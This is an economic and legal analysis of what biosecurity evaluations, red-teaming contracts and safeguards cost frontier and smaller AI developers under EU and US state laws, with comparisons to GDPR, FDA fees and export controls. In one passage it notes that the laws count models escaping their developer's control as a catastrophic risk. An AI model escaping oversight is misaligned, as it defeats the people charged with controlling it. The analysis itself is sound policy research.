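Growing training budgets won't necessarily make testing more affordable for everyone. Epoch AI projected in an earlier study that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the extended package would cost at most about half a percent of that. But budgets aren't growing in the same way at the cheap end of the market. If V4-Flash's final training run cost about $4 million, the extended package would cost 66% to 125% as much as the run, a larger share than for V3.

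These costs are largest relative to computing costs when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. The basic package would add more than 60% to the computing cost of the larger SEA-LION model, and it would cost at least four times as much as the computing for the smaller one. Even a $20,000 round of benchmarks would add about 12% to the larger model's computing cost. These percentages are a poor guide to whether an organisation can pay, since $20,000 is a small sum for most companies. At these ratios, though, a firm releasing dozens of cheap fine-tunes probably couldn't sensibly test each one as if it were a new model.

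Belfield has a reply to the worry about small developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of development if rules applied only above a computing threshold, because a developer that can afford so much computing can afford the scrutiny. He discusses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Denain and Wu's method converts this into money:

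cost = calculations / (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per hour

An H800 chip can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At a quarter of that speed and $2 an hour, a run at the threshold would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million. The extended package would then cost between 1.2% and 2.4% as much as the final run, and the middle one 0.2%. Belfield's claim therefore holds for testing, even when the comparison leaves out the rest of the developer's research spending. It does not extend to a developer below the threshold that wants to do the same tests voluntarily, or whose customers expect them.

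### Testing the result

The next table starts from the worst realistic case, the extended package with a $5 million final run, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of package | Spending it is measured against | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.8–5.3 million | $5 million | 56–106% |
| Count all costs, if they are 2.5 times the final run, as at Arcee | $2.8–5.3 million | $12.5 million | 22–42% |
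| Count all R&D computing, at the three companies' ratios | $2.8–5.3 million | $22–52 million | 5–24% |
| Count all company spending, at MiniMax's and Z.ai's ratios | $2.8–5.3 million | $49–69 million | 4–11% |
| Spread the trial and benchmark over three models | $1.3–2.1 million per model | $5 million per model | 25–42% |
| Share one trial equally among ten developers | $1.1–3.6 million | $5 million | 22–72% |
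| Use existing benchmarks | $2.4 million | $5 million | 48% |
| Add the first year of safeguards | $3.0–7.0 million | $5 million | 60–139% |

Of these changes, the choice of denominator has the largest effect. It can cut the ratio to less than a tenth of its original size, while sharing or reusing a trial cuts it to between a third and two-thirds. The wider measures are also preferable because package prices include wages and management. The cost of a final run is usually only a computing bill, so comparing the two makes testing look more expensive than it is.

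Total company spending is too broad a measure for some purposes, since it includes the cost of serving customers. For a small developer that trains its own models, the Arcee figure, which covers all spending on the model, is probably the most realistic comparison. The extended package would cost a fifth to two-fifths of that amount, which is still a heavy burden, and the middle package would cost 4%.

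Spreading costs over several models works only if the developer pays for a new training run each time, and many releases are updates to an existing model. Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that Z.ai made GLM 4.6 and 4.7 by doing more post-training on GLM 4.5. If a developer made two such updates to a $5 million model and paid for red-teaming all three versions, its testing bill would rise to between $3.8 million and $6.3 million, or 76% to 126% of the cost of the original training run.

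If the shared trial had a separate group of participants for each of the ten models, each developer's share would rise from $0.19 million to between $0.6 million and $1 million. The extended package would then cost 30% to 89% as much as the $5 million training run.

Safeguards cost between $180,000 and $1.7 million in the first year. Adding them to the basic testing package raises its cost from 2% of a $5 million training run to between 6% and 35%, so a small hosted service may spend much more on safeguards than on testing. Safeguards make less difference to the extended package.

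For a large developer, safeguards can cost more than even the extended package, because the cost of screening grows with use. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If classifiers add 1% to that bill, they cost about $24 million for six months, several times the price of the extended package. At the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system, they would cost $564 million, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. These sums equal 0.4% and 9.5% of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use. So large developers' cost advantage is big for tests but much smaller for screening.

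The choice of package still matters more than any of these adjustments. The extended package costs 28 to 53 times as much as the basic one, while comparing costs with total company spending instead of the final run changes the ratio by a factor of 10 to 14. A developer with a $5 million final run would spend $0.69 million if it used existing benchmarks, paid for red-teaming and covered a tenth of the cost of a shared trial. That is 14% of the final run, about 6% of total costs at Arcee's ratio, and 1% to 3% of R&D computing at the ratios of the three larger companies. If its model does badly on the benchmarks, the developer can stop after spending $20,000, or 0.4% of the final run.

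## Which developers do the rules oblige to pay?

Few smaller developers have a legal duty to pay for biological testing or safeguards. California, New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. The European Union's rules cover models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power and set no minimum revenue, so they are the most likely to cover a mid-size firm. But a model can fall below all of these thresholds for computing power and still be good at biology.

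### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a copyright policy. The safety duties apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, these are the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based partly on its capabilities.

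A run of 10²⁵ calculations costs about $22 million at the chip speed and prices used earlier for Belfield's threshold. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the number of companies above 10²⁵ calculations at 5 to 15 worldwide.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. A provider that doesn't sign it has to demonstrate compliance some other way. Under the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories run quick tests during development and carry out a full risk assessment before release. If they find the risk unacceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess the model again.

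Every signatory has to consider biological risk, even if its model isn't meant for biology. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code also requires signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to internal tests, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply, and similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The other is for a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

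Both exemptions could help a small firm. For the first, it can compare benchmark scores for under $20,000, although a full comparison may need details that a competitor keeps secret. Few suppliers test for biological risk, so a firm that they all turn down may qualify for the second. That would save the firm money, but its model would then reach the market without an outside check.

The Code makes other allowances for cost. Signatories usually have to use state-of-the-art methods, but a simpler method is enough if it conclusively rules out the risk. They don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and the Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Small and medium-sized firms may get simpler ways to comply, including exemptions from some reporting. None of these allowances exempts a small firm from assessing the risk.

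The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and older models have until August 2027.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are nearly identical in scope. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

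An amendment replaced New York's original test with the $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that its law also takes effect at the start of 2027 but its audit duty begins a year later.

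| Law | Who owes the main duties | What they owe on biological risk | What other developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for Code signatories | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ calculations) | Full assessment before release, outside evaluation, safeguards if needed | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Above 10²⁶ only: a short release report and incident reports. Below 10²⁶: nothing |
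| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, with the framework described "in detail" | Same, with an exemption for academic research at New York colleges |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same, plus an annual independent audit, both from 2028 | Same as California |

All three states define catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definitions exclude information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by showing that a textbook gives similar information, but not by showing that a rival's free model does.

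The state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk and uses third parties, but they don't require any particular test. The developer's testing bill therefore depends largely on what it promises. If it commits to an annual wet-lab trial, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping one. If it promises only "appropriate evaluations", it can probably satisfy the law with benchmarks and a short expert review. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

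The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly check on those promises. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer reviews its compliance and internal controls. The auditor needs access to experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't have to test the model. The auditor could therefore find that a developer fully complied with a weak framework.

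Auditors may be hard to find when Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028. An early draft of California's bill also required audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Developers can't easily avoid these laws by moving. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere.

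### What compliance might cost

The state laws don't specify what these duties cost, so these are rough estimates based on assumed staffing. A large developer that employs two to six people at $200,000 a year each to write the framework, keep records and publish reports would spend $0.4 million to $1.2 million a year. An audit by four people for two months at $250 an hour would cost about $330,000, and one by ten people for four months at $400 an hour would cost about $2.6 million. The total is $0.7 million to $3.8 million a year, or 0.15% to 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

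New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the laws. Both laws divide this cost "pro rata", but the fee clauses don't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If an office costs $2 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each pays $250,000. Equal shares would be another fixed cost, and the smallest company in the group would pay the largest fraction of its revenue.

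These figures exclude the tests, and most of the money would pay for work that covers several risks at once. The state definition of catastrophic risk puts biological weapons in one category with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two other categories cover serious crimes that a model commits without supervision and models that escape their developer's control. A developer would need nearly all the same lawyers and auditors even if the law left out biology. The prices in earlier sections are therefore a better guide to biosecurity costs than the total cost of complying with a law.

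A frontier developer below $500 million pays very little. Its release report gives the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A model card, the summary that many developers already publish, can serve as the report. One employee could write it in a week or two, so $10,000 to $30,000, including legal advice, seems a generous estimate. The developer also has to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In those two states, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

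The European duties could cost a mid-size firm more. A $0.5 million biology red-teaming contract would be about 2% of the cost of a $22 million training run. If the firm spent the same on each of the other three specified risks, the total would be $2 million, or 9%. Those three amounts are guesses, and the firm could spend less if a cheaper test ruled out a risk.

### Where smaller developers fall

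The next table compares some of the models from the last section with the two computing thresholds. The DeepSeek figures assume six calculations per active parameter for each training token. The others multiply chip-hours by a quarter of the chips' peak speed. Olmo's chip-hours are inferred from its cost, assuming $2 an hour.

| Model | Estimated calculations | Share of EU threshold | Share of state threshold |
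|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2,200% | 220% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 19% | 1.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% | 1.2% |
| SEA-LION (70B), fine-tuning only | 6.8 × 10²² | 0.7% | 0.07% |

A mid-size firm that trains its own models is likely to reach the European threshold first. Arcee spent $20 million on four models, which at these prices wouldn't quite pay for one training run of 10²⁵ calculations. If it doubled its budget and put most of the money into one model, it would probably cross the European threshold, but it would still be far below the American one.

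Provos's worry about newcomers applies less to the state laws as enacted, because a newcomer without revenue has to submit only the short reports, even if it trains a very large model. The exception is a newcomer controlled by a bigger company, because the parent's revenue counts too. His worry applies more to the European rules, which have no revenue test.

Firms that train capable models with relatively little compute fall outside the state laws but are close to the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro excludes post-training, which may well have taken the total past that threshold. The state laws also exempt some such models made by rich companies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss seems to fall far below the state threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the duty to publish a framework covers only frontier models.

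The rules mostly don't apply to firms that fine-tune other companies' models. The state laws count both the original training and later fine-tuning toward a model's computing total. But California and New York also require the developer itself to have used enough computing to meet the threshold, which probably excludes anyone who makes a light modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a modified model only if it used more than about a third of the original's training computing. Cursor would easily exceed that share, since its employee said that its own training accounted for about three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2, but SEA-LION almost certainly would not.

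The rules wouldn't cover academic groups that build biological tools, even if those groups used much more computing power. The state laws cover only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for many tasks. A model trained on protein sequences to design proteins probably doesn't qualify. The exemption for academic research in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* therefore makes little practical difference to these groups.

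### Pressure on firms that the laws exempt

An exempt firm might still have to pay for testing if a customer or insurer requires it. Large developers will publish frameworks and summaries of their tests, and a drug company comparing suppliers could ask a small developer for the same. Benchmark results would cost the small developer under $20,000, but an independent red-teaming report would cost $75,000 or more. A government department could make such a report a condition of a contract. An insurer could ask for one before covering the firm, though it would struggle to price the policy because there is no record of past claims and the worst losses would be enormous.

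Large firms' voluntary practices could also become obligations. The state laws require frameworks to address "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers have the most influence over what those are. If they all started running wet-lab trials, a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would find it awkward to explain why it didn't. Growing firms also have to plan ahead, because a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and has to hire an auditor by about the start of April.

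So far, though, this pressure doesn't seem to have had much effect, judging by the gaps in testing and safeguards found by SecureBio and by Ho and Berg. Buyers may care more about price and performance, and most have no use for a virology test.

Competition can also push standards down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for safeguards, its rivals face pressure to match it. Outsiders often can't detect this, because companies rely on their own private tests. A small firm that follows industry practice could therefore copy a lenient company as easily as a strict one.

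### Cheap models that are good at biology

The case for thresholds based on computing or revenue is that a small firm's model is usually behind the best ones and so less dangerous, but the lag is now short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed models, in line with SecureBio's estimate. Neither estimate is specific to making biological weapons, and a model can match another on benchmarks while being less useful in practice. If the lag is roughly right for biology, the laws ensure that developers assess the first model with a dangerous ability, but about four months later someone may be able to download an equivalent from a developer with no duty to test it.

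Four months is also much shorter than the roughly 14 months a developer could wait for results from a shared wet-lab trial. By then, comparable open-weight models might have been available for ten months.

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also wrote that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027.

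New York's original law went slightly further by covering some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But its main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, so developers that had spent less would have been exempt from those duties even if they made the same kind of distilled model. The amended law dropped the distillation provision.

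### Who would pay under a capability threshold

A capability threshold would apply the duties to any model that performed well enough on dangerous tasks, whatever it cost to train. It could cover a cheap model that was unusually good at biology while exempting a more expensive one that wasn't. But a developer can't know whether a model is above the threshold until someone tests it, so even developers whose models fall below it would have to pay for a test. California's review has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. They can predict how much computing they will use much more easily than how a model will score on a benchmark.

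Most firms could afford the first test, biology benchmarks. A law could require them for every model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training a model at that threshold costs about $2.2 million, so the $20,000 for benchmarks would add less than 1%.

After a high score, red-teaming and a first year of safeguards would bring a developer's total bill to between $275,000 and $2.3 million. That is 5% to 41% of the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, though a much smaller share of its developer's total spending. If open-weight models keep catching up with frontier models within months, more small developers will cross a fixed capability threshold each year and face these costs.

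Setting the threshold is difficult too. A threshold at expert level on the Virology Capabilities Test would cover many recent models, but it is unclear how much such models help novices in the laboratory. A law based on the benchmark could therefore make small firms pay for safeguards on models that give little practical help. Basing the law on laboratory results instead would require an expensive trial to determine which developers it covered.

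Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They conclude that the evidence on biology is too limited to support a number. A legislature that wanted a biological threshold today would have to choose one without a good estimate of the harm above or below it.

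The release factor would also put the strictest threshold on the developers that earn the least from their models. If the factor is 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights, the same model would count as 15 times as harmful if its developer published the weights. A company that vets its customers could therefore cross the threshold much later than an open-weight developer, and could charge those customers for the safeguards, while the open-weight developer would earn nothing from each download.

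A capability threshold would also give developers a reason to test badly. A model scores lower if nobody tries hard to raise its score, and a low score would save the firm up to $2.3 million. Regulators could set rules for how hard a developer must try, or have someone else run the test. Either would make the cheap initial test more expensive. Computing thresholds are easier to check because chip-hours leave records and bills, but they are a poor measure of a model's virology capabilities.

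## Is money what keeps smaller developers out?

Money probably doesn't keep out most firms that train their own models. Full red-teaming and a year of safeguards might raise such a firm's costs by 5% to 17%, which would deter only firms that barely expected to make a profit. The expense could deter a larger share of firms that fine-tune models cheaply. Delay may hurt a small developer more than the expense does, since a one-month delay can cost it as much as spending $1 million on tests and safeguards. Few smaller developers are legally required to test, so those that can't afford to can usually release their models untested.

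### How a fixed cost deters entry

Economists usually assume that a firm enters a market if it expects to earn more than it spends. A fixed compliance cost raises the sales it needs:

break-even sales = (development cost + fixed compliance cost) / margin

The margin is the share of each dollar of sales that remains after the firm has paid to serve its customers. Take a developer whose final training run costs $5 million and whose total development costs are $12.5 million, the same ratio as at Arcee. With an assumed margin of 50%, it needs sales of $25 million to break even. Suppose it also has to spend $1 million on red-teaming and first-year safeguards, which is within the $0.7 million to $2.2 million range that earlier prices imply. It now needs $27 million. (The example treats the whole bill as fixed, because most of it is for staff.)

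| | Firm just above the line | Firm well above it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | $26 million | $50 million |
| Left after serving customers | $13 million | $25 million |
| Profit without biosecurity costs | $0.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Profit with them | –$0.5 million | $11.5 million |

The burden ratio is 8% for both firms, but only the first stays out. Whether a cost deters a firm depends on the profit it expected, which a comparison with training budgets doesn't capture.

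A real firm wouldn't know in advance what it will have to pay, because it needs red-teaming and safeguards only if its model does well on biology benchmarks. If the first firm thinks there is a 30% chance that its model will do well, its expected cost is $320,000, including $20,000 for the benchmarks. It would still expect a small profit and would enter.

Once the firm has trained the model, it can't recover the $12.5 million, so it would rather pay the $1 million and collect $13 million than abandon the release. A cost like this can therefore stop a firm from starting if the firm foresees it, but rarely stops one that discovers it after training.

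A shortage of cash can also stop a profitable firm. If the second firm has raised only $13 million, it can develop the model but can't pay for the tests and safeguards before its first customers arrive. It would need an investor to advance the rest, and one shouldn't be too hard to find if the sales forecast is credible.

### GDPR and the app market

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a well-studied example of a rule that raised costs for a great many small developers. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that the law, which took effect in May 2018, caused over a third of the available apps to leave the store and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%.

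Many of the missing apps would have been popular. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as entry overall, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. If developers could have predicted success, the higher cost would have eliminated only apps that few people wanted. Average use per app rose among apps launched after the law, which fits the theory that a new app now needed more users to cover its costs.

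The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. GDPR covers any firm that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever the firm is based, so hardly any apps were unaffected. Janßen and colleagues found that entry to Apple's store had also halved by late 2018. This makes a change in Google's own policies an unlikely explanation, but something else could have affected both stores.

The timing also leaves some doubt about how much of the decline GDPR caused. Entry began to fall around the middle of 2017, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers preparing for the law. But in their data, Google searches for GDPR rose only slightly before the quarter in which it took effect. Some of the early decline may have had another cause, and if so, the 47.2% figure overstates the law's effect.

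GDPR also reduced some developers' income. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Biological safeguards can also reduce income when they turn away legitimate customers. If mistaken refusals cost the first firm in the example 5% of its sales, it would lose another $650,000, more than its entire expected profit.

Apps are a poor comparison for companies that train large models, but a better one for developers who do light fine-tuning. Janßen and colleagues estimate that Android apps brought in $42.8 billion in 2016, or about $20,000 for each of the 2.1 million apps then in Google's store. Most presumably earned far less than this average, so even a few thousand dollars of legal work could make an app unprofitable. Similarly, fine-tuning the smaller SEA-LION model used at most about $22,000 of computing, and a compulsory $100,000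 package of tests could easily end a project of that size.

### Which firms spend most on compliance?

Across the American economy, mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bills on regulatory compliance, although a fixed cost should take the largest share of the smallest firms' budgets. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) estimated each firm's share by combining data on the jobs at individual workplaces with descriptions of the tasks in each job. The average was 1.34%.

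In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share is highest for firms with around 500 employees, at 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25% higher than the smallest firms'.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible influences on this pattern: fixed costs, rules that vary with a firm's size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs help explain why the share is lower for the largest firms than for mid-sized ones. Exemptions for small firms could explain why it is low for the smallest.

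AI rules may produce a similar pattern. The American state laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so the burden should be heaviest for firms just above that line. Europe has no revenue test, so the burden there should be heaviest for a mid-size firm that has just crossed the computing threshold. Both kinds of firm are larger than the start-ups people usually picture in this debate.

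The study covers only existing firms, though, so it misses those that never started because compliance was too expensive. It also leaves out compliance work that firms buy from outsiders. Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a summary of the same research, cites surveys in which outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But a small AI developer without biologists would buy most of its red-teaming from outside, and this method would miss that spending.

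### Drug fees and device approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies to review new drugs. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the 2027 financial year. A business with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can have the fee waived for its first application, according to FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business*.

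FDA granted the equivalent of ten full small-business waivers in the 2025 financial year, compared with 68 full fees paid, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. It granted 126 from 2019 to 2025, or about 14% of all applications counted this way. These numbers don't show how many of the firms would have stayed out without a waiver. Waivers fell from 24 in 2023 to ten in 2025, which suggests that the number of small firms applying depends on much besides the fee.

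Even a fee of several million dollars is small compared with the cost of developing a drug. *FDA User Fees* (2023), by ASPE, the research office of the US health department, estimates that fees make up about 1% of that cost once failures and the cost of tying up money for years are included. It concludes that fees probably don't often determine whether a company brings a product to market.

The evidence is less reassuring for generic drugs, which are cheaper to develop. The application fee averages 1.7% of expected development costs but can reach 7%. ASPE cites one study that concluded the first generic drug fees, introduced in 2012, created barriers to entry, and another that found they burdened small and new firms disproportionately. The government later replaced that fee structure.

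A $0.5 million red-teaming contract would be 4% of the example firm's development costs, and the full $1 million would be 8%. Both are well above the 1% for new drugs, and 8% is slightly above the top of the range for generics. For a developer with a $500 million training run, the red-teaming contract would be 0.1% of the cost of the run alone. The drug evidence therefore suggests that large developers would hardly notice the cost, but it leaves more doubt about small ones.

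Drug fees also pay only for the FDA's review, not for the clinical trials it requires, which cost far more. Uplift studies and red-teaming are more like the trials, because the developer has to produce the evidence itself. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a study of medical devices, is more useful here. It compares types of established device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. Entry and innovation increased for the deregulated types, and innovation increased most among smaller, less experienced firms.

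Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, gives numbers from an earlier version of that paper. When the FDA moved a type of device out of its strictest category, the number of new devices per year rose by 2.3, from a base of 0.5. About 30% came from firms new to the market. So approval rules held back established companies too, which doesn't fit a simple story of regulation protecting large firms from competition.

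Rogers's study has a stronger design than the GDPR study because it compares affected products with unaffected ones. Its results probably overstate what would happen in AI, though, because none of the AI laws described earlier makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. If a government required such approval, the device results would be a better guide to the effects than the drug fees.

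### Is there a regulatory moat?

Provos argues that safety requirements give large companies an advantage over challengers because large companies already pay for evaluators and lawyers. The app and device studies provide some support for this argument. When rules cost enough, fewer new products appear, and many of the missing ones would have been useful. The drug evidence mostly contradicts the argument, at least when the cost is about 1% of development spending.

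Wilson replies that the main barrier to competitors is the cost of training. She is right that training costs much more than testing, but testing could still deter some firms, because a firm has to cover both. If computing already takes nearly all of a firm's expected profit, the added cost of testing can make it give up.

The number of firms in that position matters more. Suppose 100 firms are considering entry, with expected sales spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and all have the costs in the example. Without biosecurity costs, 75 enter. With the $1 million bill, 73 do. If the final training run costs $5 million more instead, only 65 do. Established companies would gain very little from having 73 competitors instead of 75. The bill would deter more firms if most of them expected sales close to the break-even point.

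Talent and distribution (getting a product to customers) are harder to price. MiniMax spent about $172 million in nine months on everything other than computing for research, and Z.ai spent about $129 million in six months. These totals include staff and the cost of serving customers. Full red-teaming and a year of safeguards would cost at most $2.2 million, less than 2% of either total. A newcomer that wants to compete at that level first has to find far more money for other expenses.

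Wilson's reply is therefore more convincing for firms that train large models, while Provos's argument is more convincing for cheap projects. Provos's argument would also be stronger if lawmakers removed the exemptions or required every developer to run its own wet-lab trial. A $1.9 million trial would add 15% to the example firm's development costs and raise its break-even sales by $3.8 million, before the firm paid for anything else.

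### A shortage of people

A firm with enough money may still be unable to find people to do the work. METR argues that a shortage of talent, especially people who are very good at running operations, limits laboratory trials more than cost does. The organisers of the Active Site trial had to obtain ethics approval, pilot the tasks and recruit participants. Later trials may also need people who can read hundreds of pages of conversations and spot where a model gave wrong advice.

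The claim comes from someone who helped run the trial, and he presents it as a personal view. He also wants Active Site to recruit good staff, so he has some reason to emphasise the shortage. But four people spent more than a year on one trial, and he expects it to be substantially harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts, partly because experts are harder to recruit than novices.

Over several years, a shortage of staff is a matter of price, because higher pay attracts people into the field. Over a few months, higher pay mostly moves the same specialists from one employer to another. Suppose five suppliers can each complete four 12-week red-teaming contracts a year, or 20 in total. If eight large developers each want three, they need 24, and a small firm can get a contract only by outbidding one of them.

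The shortage probably hurts small firms more, because large developers can employ specialists permanently and offer suppliers repeat business. It matters less for firms that only need to run benchmarks, which ordinary engineers can do. Academic groups that build biological tools already have biologists, but they may lack the security specialists and operations staff to run a managed-access service.

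Access to tests could be a similar problem. The European Commission is keeping its new tests private, and a company has to ask SecureBio for the BioTIER prompts. Such restrictions make sense because the questions can contain dangerous information. But whoever controls a test has to decide whom to trust, and a well-known laboratory is easier to vet than a start-up with six employees. Nobody seems to have published how often small firms ask for restricted tests and fail to get them, so this disadvantage is plausible but unproven.

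### The cost of waiting

Some outside testers of leading models, mostly in cybersecurity, told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the problem arises because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

This shortage of time is largely the developer's own choice. A small developer could give its testers a full month, but it would lose sales in the meantime. Suppose newer models will replace a model one year after its planned release date, even if it comes out late. A one-month delay then costs the first firm in the example a twelfth of its $26 million in sales. At a 50% margin, that is about $1.1 million in lost profit, slightly more than the whole bill for red-teaming and safeguards.

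Delays cost less in industries where products last longer. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* describes a study by the economist Stern, who found that the first company with a new kind of medical device spends 34% longer in approval than the next one, a difference of a little over seven months. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs upward of 7% of the product's lifetime revenue, or around 1% a month. An AI model that sells for only a year loses about 8% of its lifetime revenue for each month of delay.

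The same delay costs the second firm in the example more, about $2.1 million, but the firm still makes a profit of about $9.4 million after paying for the tests and safeguards. A large developer can also keep selling its previous model while testers finish, whereas a start-up with one product has nothing else to sell and still has to pay its staff.

Building safeguards in advance can shorten the wait. METR advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed, and earlier estimates put the work at three to nine months. If the first firm started only after a high benchmark score, even a three-month delay would cost it about $3.25 million in lost sales, net of the cost of serving customers. Two engineers could build a basic classifier in that time for $100,000. If there is a 30% chance that the model needs one, building it early avoids an expected loss of nearly $1 million.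 A small firm with little cash might still put off the spending and risk the much larger loss.

### Export controls

An ordinary red-teaming exercise may require a US export license. US export rules cover some technical information about dangerous pathogens and toxins, as well as the goods themselves. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that this rule could apply when an American tester sends results to a British colleague in California.

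Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department's rules cover information with both civilian and military uses, such as proprietary methods for producing ricin. They often require no licence to share biological technology with people from the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules cover agents designed or modified for military use and require permission to share with almost any foreign recipient. Both exempt information that is already public, but a company's confidential test results generally wouldn't qualify.

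Permission can take a month or more, while developers try to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues think a developer must therefore delay the release, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law. A delay would cost the narrow entrant about $1.1 million by the calculation above, probably far more than it would pay its lawyer. Using only American testers would shrink an already small pool of specialists, many of whom are foreign nationals.

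Large companies struggle with these rules too. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation so that developers wouldn't need individual licences for this kind of testing. But small firms probably have a harder time. Both departments can approve several years of repeated transfers to named people or organisations, so a company that tests every few months can apply once and spread the expense over many models. A firm with one model bears the whole expense for a single round of tests. It is also less likely to employ anyone who would recognise the problem, and may break the rules without knowing.

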